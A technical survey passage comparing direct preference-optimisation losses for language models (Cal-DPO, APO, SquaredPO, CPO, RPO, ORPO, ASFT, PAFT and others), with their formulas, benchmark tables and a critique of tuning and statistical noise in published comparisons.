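| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

The gains are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. DPO-Positive's advantage on IFEval also disappeared with the larger model.

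#### Fixed targets in Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response its own target. With $g = \hat r/\beta$ for the log-ratio, their loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(g_w - g_l) + \Big(g_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(g_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets are +5 for the preferred response's log-ratio and −5 for the other's. The squared terms add up to 18 for log-ratios of +2 and −2, but 50 for −2 and −6. They also dominate the start of training, when their gradient on each log-ratio has size 10, compared with 0.5 for the preference term. Cal-DPO is therefore closer to fitting fixed targets than to a slight adjustment of DPO.

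On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses stayed more likely than under the reference model when trained with Cal-DPO, but became less likely with DPO. The starting model, Zephyr-7B-SFT, scored 28.1 on GSM8K, compared with 21.8 after DPO and 34.9 after Cal-DPO. SLiC, a pairwise loss that stops increasing the margin once it is large enough, reached 33.7 without setting a target for either response, so limiting the margin may account for much of the improvement. With GPT-4 as judge, Cal-DPO's average win rate was 67.5% on summaries and 69.1% on dialogue, compared with 64.4% and 64.3% for DPO and 65.9% and 63.3% for DPO-Positive.

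#### Choosing the direction with APO

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets the developer decide which way the chosen response should move. Its two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, and suits a model whose answers are already better than the chosen ones.

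DPO's gradient also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, but it gives both responses the same weight. Suppose the implicit rewards are −0.2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. The large margin reduces DPO's weight to 0.003, so DPO does little to restore the chosen response's probability. APO-zero weights the two responses separately. The chosen response gets a weight of 0.25, the maximum for this loss, and the rejected one gets only 0.002.

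The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The figures are the largest gains among 18 checkpoints, first on the June 2024 questions and then on the August 2024 ones:

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, chosen responses mostly from weaker models | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
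| The model's own samples | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| CLAIR revisions by a stronger model | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| A stronger model's answers over the model's own | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

In the first three rows, the better APO loss is the one we would expect from the quality of the chosen responses. The size of its lead over DPO is much less certain. On CLAIR pairs, APO-zero was 7.1 points ahead of DPO on the June questions but only 0.9 ahead on the August ones. The last row doesn't fit this expectation, since APO-zero should have done well with a stronger model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers alone gained 2.45 and 5.05 points.

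#### Changing the penalty or the push

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the way DPO measures drift. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor of $t$, the KL penalty depends on $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If a response outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best policy under this objective gives both responses in the pair at most 37% of their reference probability. The DPO loss therefore permits this policy, but training may not reach it.

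SquaredPO instead uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest when the probability doesn't change. The implicit reward becomes $\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$, so a response that has fallen to a seventh of its reference probability has an effective β seven times as large. χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, has its minimum at about 0.57 times the reference probability, so it protects against displacement less fully than SquaredPO does.

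Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO aims to reduce squeezing by pushing down a rejected response's probability less strongly once its tokens have become very unlikely. In their Pythia test, it raised the log-probability of chosen responses by about 1.2, and the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.4 to 3.9 instead of 27.6. Cal-DPO also raised the log-probability of chosen responses, by 1.0, while IPO lowered it by 1.0.

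### Does preventing displacement improve the model?

In short training runs on chat or summaries, preventing displacement seems to add little. After one epoch, Pipano and colleagues' DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.2% for their SquaredPO model. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method. None of the methods, including Cal-DPO and APO-zero, clearly beat DPO, so some of the gains in the original papers probably came from unequal tuning.

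The benefit is clearer in longer runs. These are Pipano and colleagues' win rates against the starting model on Reddit summaries:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but never did better than DPO had after one epoch, so a developer who stops DPO early would gain little from SquaredPO on this task. The chosen responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO, so limiting that loss was enough to prevent the decline.

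A model can lose other abilities even when training keeps the chosen responses likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings, using length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. Across eight random seeds, the chosen responses' probability stayed almost constant, while the rejected responses' probability per token fell by a factor of about a million. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing and fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, but it fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The preference data contained no examples of the sorting task, whose one-label answers were very different from the long chosen responses. Yuan didn't train a model without the supervised term, so the experiment can't show whether that term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

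## Where does supervised fine-tuning fit in?

Most of the models described so far went through supervised fine-tuning before preference training. Developers can also put a supervised term inside the preference loss, as Yuan did, combine the two kinds of training in a single stage, or run them separately and merge the results:

| Arrangement | Preference training starts from | Supervised loss applies | Examples |
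|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | SFT model | In the first stage only | DPO |
| NLL term in the preference loss | Usually the SFT model | In both stages | SLiC-HF, CPO |
| One combined stage | Base model | Throughout | ORPO, ASFT |
| Parallel training, then merging | Base model | To a separate set of weights | PAFT |

The best way to use supervised fine-tuning depends on what a model learns from comparisons that it can't learn by imitating good responses, and on whether the two kinds of training interfere with each other.

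### What imitation leaves out

The supervised loss raises the probability of the chosen response but has no term for the rejected one. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) fine-tuned the small model OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and tracked the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The rejected responses became more likely too, and some ended up more likely than the chosen ones. Both are replies to the same message in a similar style, so training a model to write one also makes it more likely to write the other.

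Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, measured how much a comparison adds to imitation. Their loss combines a preference term with a supervised one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\;\delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The preference term is a hinge loss, which stays positive until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ. With δ = 1, log-probabilities of −40 and −40.5 give a loss of 0.5, so training widens the gap. Once the rejected response's log-probability falls to −41, the hinge loss is zero and only the supervised term still affects training. The supervised target is either a demonstration from the SFT data or the best of several samples from the SFT model. Switching between them changed the results by about one point.

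The researchers started from a 770-million-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared eight samples per post, and the same model then judged the trained summarisers against human-written summaries:

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on summaries that people preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
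| SLiC-HF, on ranked samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The gap between the last two rows is probably too large, because the judge had also labelled the training pairs and the SLiC-HF summaries were a third longer. But when people chose the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts, they picked the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the one from further SFT 5% of the time. SLiC-HF also led when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

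### When DPO turns into fine-tuning

In one setting, a comparison adds almost nothing to imitation. Pan and colleagues proved this for DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses that the current policy keeps generating. In the DPO gradient, each pair has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. If β is small, the implicit rewards are close to zero and every pair has a weight of about β/2. The average gradient is then

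$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

The second average is zero. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing down every response in proportion to how often the policy writes it has no effect overall. What remains is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A more exact calculation adds a penalty on drift:

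$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The approximation requires small margins, which a small β alone doesn't guarantee. At β = 0.1, a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios gives a margin of 2, which cuts a pair's weight to about a quarter of its initial value. Pairs then no longer count equally, and the rejected responses stop cancelling out.

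Pan and colleagues tested the theorem on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using the best of the five ranked responses to each UltraFeedback prompt as the chosen one. DPO with self-generated rejected responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 37.6, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8. With the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods were within a point of each other on the other four benchmarks.

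The theorem holds only if rejected responses are generated afresh at every step. SPIN comes close to this setting but generates them only once per round. As the policy moves away from those responses during the round, the effects of lowering their probability no longer cancel out. SPIN improved the model much more than further SFT did.

The quality of the chosen responses probably explains why imitation worked so well for Pan and colleagues and so much less well for Zhao and colleagues. Tülu could improve a lot by imitating the best of five responses from varied sources. The Reddit summariser was imitating its own best samples, so imitation could only raise its output to the quality of those samples. In the delta learning experiments, where the chosen responses were often no better than the student's own, imitation usually made the student worse and DPO improved it.

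### Why keep a supervised term in the preference loss?

Zhao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with the supervised term, which keeps the policy close to the SFT model without a second copy of the weights in memory. Earlier work on the same loss had found that a KL penalty performed about as well. However, when they trained on stored human comparisons of other models' summaries, the policy's summaries kept getting longer despite the supervised term. They had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, which won 82.9% of the time.

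Rank Responses to align Human Feedback (RRHF), another early method, uses a similar combination for ranked lists. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a hinge loss compares the length-averaged log-probabilities of each pair of responses, and a supervised fine-tuning term applies to the best response.

Xu and colleagues proposed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) in 2024. It uses no reference model and adds an NLL term. With equal weights on the two terms, making these changes to the DPO loss gives

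$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) + \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

CPO's preference term is what DPO would use if the reference model gave every response the same probability. It does not limit drift from the SFT model, so the NLL term has to anchor the policy to the chosen responses instead. At β = 0.1, the preference term's gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is at most 0.1 in magnitude, compared with 1 for the NLL term on the chosen response. In this form, CPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty on the rejected response.

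An NLL term also makes sense alongside a reference model, because it counteracts likelihood displacement. Its push on the chosen response doesn't fade as the margin grows, whereas DPO's does. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens and the developer divides the NLL term by length, so its push has a strength of 0.005. At β = 0.1, DPO's push starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.002 at a margin of 4. The NLL term is therefore minor at first and dominates only after DPO has separated the pair.

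### The NLL term as protection against over-optimisation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the same problem as χPO, that estimated rewards are unreliable for responses the dataset barely covers, and arrive at the NLL term. They score each policy with a pessimistic reward function, one that fits the preference labels well but gives that policy a low reward, and then choose the policy with the best score:

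$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward function on the dataset, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The objective subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

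Liu and colleagues then swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a given reward function. The best policy is now the reference model reweighted by reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and the largest value of its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. This leaves only a minimisation over reward functions:

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y')\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

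Writing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$. Apart from a constant, the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the added term is the NLL term. The researchers call this method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and point out that β changes only the strength of DPO's push on a pair, whereas the added term changes the direction of that push.

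They illustrate the benefit with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model writes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which A beat B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the policy never writes B, so a policy that writes A and C equally often has the same loss as one that always writes A. With the NLL term, only the policy that always writes A minimises the loss. But the term doesn't depend on C's reward, so it would favour A just as strongly if C were the best response.

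#### What the guarantee assumes

The gap between a comparison policy's average reward and the trained policy's shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward function is among the candidates, with values between 0 and $R$. The dataset must also cover the differences between the comparison policy's responses and the baseline's, though it need not cover every possible response.

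Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires a further condition on the set of candidate reward functions, similar to convexity. Linear reward models satisfy it, but the rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex set. The bound also contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. The theory is therefore a good reason to add the term, but it doesn't help much in choosing the term's size or the number of pairs.

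#### Small gains on chat

Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their experiments. According to the formula, the supervised push on a chosen response is then only 1% of DPO's initial push. Even so, the chosen responses kept a notably higher probability than under DPO. The benchmark results improved much less:

| Starting model and data | Measure | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.15 | 23.28 |
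| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma-7B, a mix of 7,000 pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| Gemma-7B, a mix of 7,000 pairs | MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |

With GPT-4 as the judge on 150 held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% for Mistral and 54% to 46% for Gemma. Chance could easily produce these margins. RPO's supervised fine-tuning term clearly helps maintain the probability of chosen responses, but its benefit on chat is much less certain.

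### Fine-tuning and preference training in one stage

Hong and colleagues wanted to skip the separate SFT stage altogether. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains a base model directly on preference pairs. As *RainbowPO* (2024) notes, it resembles CPO in having a supervised loss and no reference model, but it also averages over length and compares odds instead of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log P_w + \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)\right],\qquad P_i = \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)^{1/|y_i|}$$

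$P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If the chosen response has $P$ = 0.8 and the rejected one has $P$ = 0.4, their odds are 4 and about 0.67, so the odds ratio is 6. The ratio of the probabilities themselves would reach 6 only if the rejected response's $P$ fell to about 0.13.

The odds ratio therefore reaches the same value inside σ with less suppression of the rejected response. Hong and colleagues argue that this matters in single-stage training, because the base model hasn't yet learned to answer questions and heavy suppression could make its text degenerate. The advantage nearly disappears when both responses are unlikely. If $P$ is 0.02 for one response and 0.01 for the other, the odds ratio is 2.02 and the probability ratio is 2.

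The preference term has a small role in the original recipe. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B. If the chosen response has $P$ = 0.5 and the rejected one $P$ = 0.4, the preference term pushes $\log P_w$ up with a strength of 0.08 and $\log P_l$ down with a strength of 0.07, while the supervised term pushes $\log P_w$ up with a strength of 1. Hong and colleagues deliberately kept the preference term small because they believed a minor penalty on rejected responses was enough.

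After one epoch of ORPO on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a raw win rate of 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 12.2% with a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr-β, a Mistral model with separate SFT and DPO stages, had 11.0%. The two-stage models trained for the ORPO paper did much worse. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.8% after SFT and DPO and 6.4% after ORPO, and the two-stage Llama-2 produced output that could not be evaluated. Failures this severe suggest a problem with the baselines, so these comparisons are weak evidence for ORPO.

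ORPO needs two forward passes per pair while DPO needs four, but DPO can avoid much of the extra computation if the reference model's probabilities are computed in advance. ORPO also made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike than DPO did. For Phi-2, their average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO.

Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same odds to each response separately. Because σ turns the logarithm of the odds back into $P$, its loss simplifies to

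$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w - \lambda\big[\log P_w + \log(1-P_l)\big]$$

In ASFT, the log-likelihood of the chosen response, $\log P_w$, appears in both the supervised and preference terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues showed that ORPO's preference term also contains $-\log P_w$, and suspected that the supervised term was redundant in both methods. The argument for redundancy is stronger for ASFT, because other parts of ORPO's preference term can offset $-\log P_w$. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one give nearly the same preference loss as 0.2 and 0.14. ORPO's preference term therefore can't keep the chosen response's probability from falling without the supervised term.

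### Does a separate stage work better?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested each arrangement on Llama 3.1 8B. They used UltraFeedback for both fine-tuning and preference training, so the separate SFT stage had no extra data. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled:

| Preference training starts from | Method | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | SFT only | – | 6.7 | 3.5 |
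| Base model | ORPO | Yes | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base model | ASFT | Yes | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT model | ORPO | Yes | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | ASFT | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT model | ORPO | No | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | ASFT | No | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT model | DPO | No | 23.4 | 17.5 |

A separate SFT stage didn't help while the supervised term stayed in the loss, and ORPO's score fell slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4. Removing the term after fine-tuning raised ORPO's score to 24.1, about level with DPO's. Adding a β that scales the log-odds, which neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had, brought further gains of 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in a related setup.

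The first row also limits how far Pan and colleagues' result generalises. Llama fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's usual chosen responses did far worse than Llama trained with DPO, but Pan and colleagues had selected better responses and started from a model that had already had much more fine-tuning.

The strength of the supervised term may explain much of the difference between these results and Liu and colleagues' experiments, where adding an NLL term after fine-tuning slightly improved DPO. ORPO's supervised term has a fixed weight of 1. For single-stage training, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1, and the largest worked best. A larger λ might have done better still, since it would have made the supervised term relatively weaker. At λ = 1, with $P$ at 0.5 and 0.4, the supervised push on the chosen response is still stronger than the preference push. In Liu and colleagues'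 setup, the supervised push starts at about 1% of DPO's. These results are therefore good evidence against a strong supervised term after fine-tuning, but they don't rule out a weak one.

The quality of the chosen responses probably matters too. Many of UltraFeedback's chosen responses came from other models of mixed quality, and a strong supervised term keeps pulling the policy back towards those responses even after the preference loss has trained it to produce better ones.

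#### How much fine-tuning data is enough?

The separate fine-tuning stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and then ran each preference method on UltraFeedback. With 5% to 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000, the models reached at least 95% of their AlpacaEval 2 score with the full set. Models without any supervised fine-tuning did clearly worse. With only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, perhaps because both use a reference model.

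This suggests that, for chat, SFT mainly teaches the base model the form of a good answer, and preference training supplies most of the later improvement. The experiment measured performance only on AlpacaEval 2. Using SFT to teach specialised knowledge or a new skill may require far more data.

### Training in parallel and merging

Preference training after SFT can damage abilities the model gained from fine-tuning, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. *PAFT* (Pentyala, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid it by running SFT and DPO separately, both from the same base model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that two objectives can't interfere during training if each has its own set of weights.

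Each run produces an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that modifies the base model, and a merging rule combines the two adapters. Simple averaging can weaken useful changes. If DPO raises one weight by 0.4 and SFT lowers it by an unimportant 0.02, the average is an increase of only 0.19. The TIES merging rule drops the smaller changes from each adapter, finds the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

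Pentyala and colleagues found that DPO left most weights almost unchanged, while SFT made small changes nearly everywhere. They therefore added a penalty on the size of SFT's changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\lVert\delta_{\text{SFT}}\rVert_1$$

Here $\delta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the change to the weights, and the penalty is the sum of its absolute values. It brought more than 90% of the changes close to zero. The researchers used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

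| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Parallel, ordinary SFT, TIES | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| Parallel, sparse SFT, TIES | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Parallel, sparse SFT, best merging rule | 65.2 | 66.3 |

The penalty made a large difference with TIES. Pentyala and colleagues report that it helped with every merging rule, but their figures show slightly worse results for both models with a simple linear combination.

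The 1.8-point gain over sequential training on Mistral is believable, and most of it came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The 7.5-point gain on Llama is much less convincing, because adding DPO after SFT lowered that model's score by nearly four points. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a similar Llama model in the same order on the same two datasets and got large improvements, though on different benchmarks. Poor settings for the sequential run could therefore explain much of the gain on Llama.

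Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about how well a model writes. Pentyala and colleagues didn't compare parallel and sequential training on AlpacaEval, where Gorbatovski and colleagues got poor results when they started preference training from a base model. Merging also makes later corrections harder, because further SFT on the merged model could erase what it has learned, and training a new adapter means merging again.

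## Which differences survive fair comparison, and what do released models use?

A poorly tuned baseline may explain much of Pentyala and colleagues' gain on Llama, and the same doubt applies to many published rankings of DPO variants. Developers often tune a new method carefully, then compare it with DPO at a default setting or with another team's DPO checkpoint. Starting models, datasets and judges also differ between papers, so two papers can report different clear winners.

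### How much do the settings matter?

A poor choice of learning rate and β can cancel the benefit of DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO over a grid of both settings on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst runs were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst DPO runs fell below the SFT model.

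Copying settings from another paper doesn't solve the problem. The best learning rate rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, then fell as models grew larger, and settings that worked well on one preference dataset didn't work well on another. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO also varied, from 0.003 for chat with an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.05 for summaries with a 3-billion one and 0.1 for mathematics with a 7-billion one. A paper that runs its DPO baseline on chat at β = 0.1 may therefore be testing DPO far from its best.

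Choosing the run with the lowest loss on held-out pairs also works badly. Mahadik and colleagues found that, on chat benchmarks, the chosen run's score was on average 62% of the way from the best to the worst. For the smallest model, the chosen run had the worst score.

One difficulty is that β changes both the meaning of the loss and the size of each update. Let Δ be the gap between the two log-ratios and η the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, a step changes Δ in proportion to

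$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, halving β therefore halves the step, even though a smaller β is supposed to let the policy move further. The loss depends only on the margin βΔ, so β = 0.01 with Δ = 40 gives the same loss as β = 0.02 with Δ = 20, because the margin is 0.4 in both cases. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports two runs with nearly the same DPO loss whose length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

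The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues got the best chat scores with a learning rate of 0.0000004 and the best scores on tests with fixed answers at five times that rate. Two judge models ranked the settings similarly for the four larger models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, but disagreed for the smallest, with a correlation of −0.27. Very small models are therefore poorly suited to choosing settings for chat. Stopping training runs early can instead save compute when comparing settings, because the first 20% to 30% of a run gave useful information about the final ranking.

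### Are the reported gains larger than the noise?

Many gains are too small for their experiments to detect reliably. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO with a fixed margin beat ordinary DPO 52.2% of the time, with a confidence interval of 45.8% to 58.7%, so either method could be better. Each method was trained only once for this comparison, so the interval doesn't account for how much the result would vary with another random seed.

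Relative percentages can make a small lead look larger. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a 12.0% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO on a Mistral model. If AlphaDPO's win rate were 30%, that would be a gain of 3.6 percentage points. On one of the Llama models, AlphaDPO did slightly better than ξ-DPO.

Repeating each run helps, but detecting a modest gain takes many runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each loss. After correction for multiple tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO came closest, scoring 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

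This result is weak evidence that the losses are equally good. A lead of 4.1 points failed the test, so the experiment could easily have missed real gains of several points. Because of a software fault, 12 of the 20 losses also each had exactly the same final training loss with every seed, which suggests that their five runs were not independent.

Li didn't tune the variants separately, and SimPO's settings look especially unsuitable. With β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, the weight on a pair's gradient falls below half its maximum only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by more than 5. The chosen response's typical token would then be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. Training will almost never reach that point, so SimPO kept giving every pair a large weight. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, also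 with Qwen2.5 models, SimPO worked best at β = 20.

The ranking reversed in the larger 7-billion-parameter model, where SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. Part of the difference between losses came from answer formatting rather than mathematical ability. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under strict formatting rules and 62.9% when the checker accepted other formats. The differences were also confined to the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K but only about half a point on the harder MATH problems.

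### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues made the comparison fairer by tuning each loss's settings. Four of their eight losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO without its supervised term) are *pairwise*, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. They class the other four (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT without its supervised term) as *pointwise*, because these push each score separately. Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, but its fixed targets outweigh that term even more at the settings used here. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the best β was 0.0003, which puts the targets at about ±1,670.

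In each experiment, every method started from the same SFT model and trained on the same pairs. The researchers tried at least six values of β per method, usually with three or four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. The search wasn't perfectly even, since they tried only one learning rate for SimPO in the 8-billion-parameter experiment.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the choice of loss made little difference. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each version of Llama 3.2 3B with reference summaries. It preferred the model's summary between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time for seven methods, 87.2% for ASFT and 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 comparisons, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way, so the order of the top seven is weak evidence of which method is better.

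The losses differed more on some other tasks. The chat columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, and the mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
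| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. This was still true when the researchers averaged each method's three best settings, so the result didn't depend on a single run. The same pattern appeared with Mistral-7B. The two groups were close with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and on mathematics at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion the pairwise losses led by about 1.5 points. All eight losses improved on the SFT model by much more than the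 gap between the groups.

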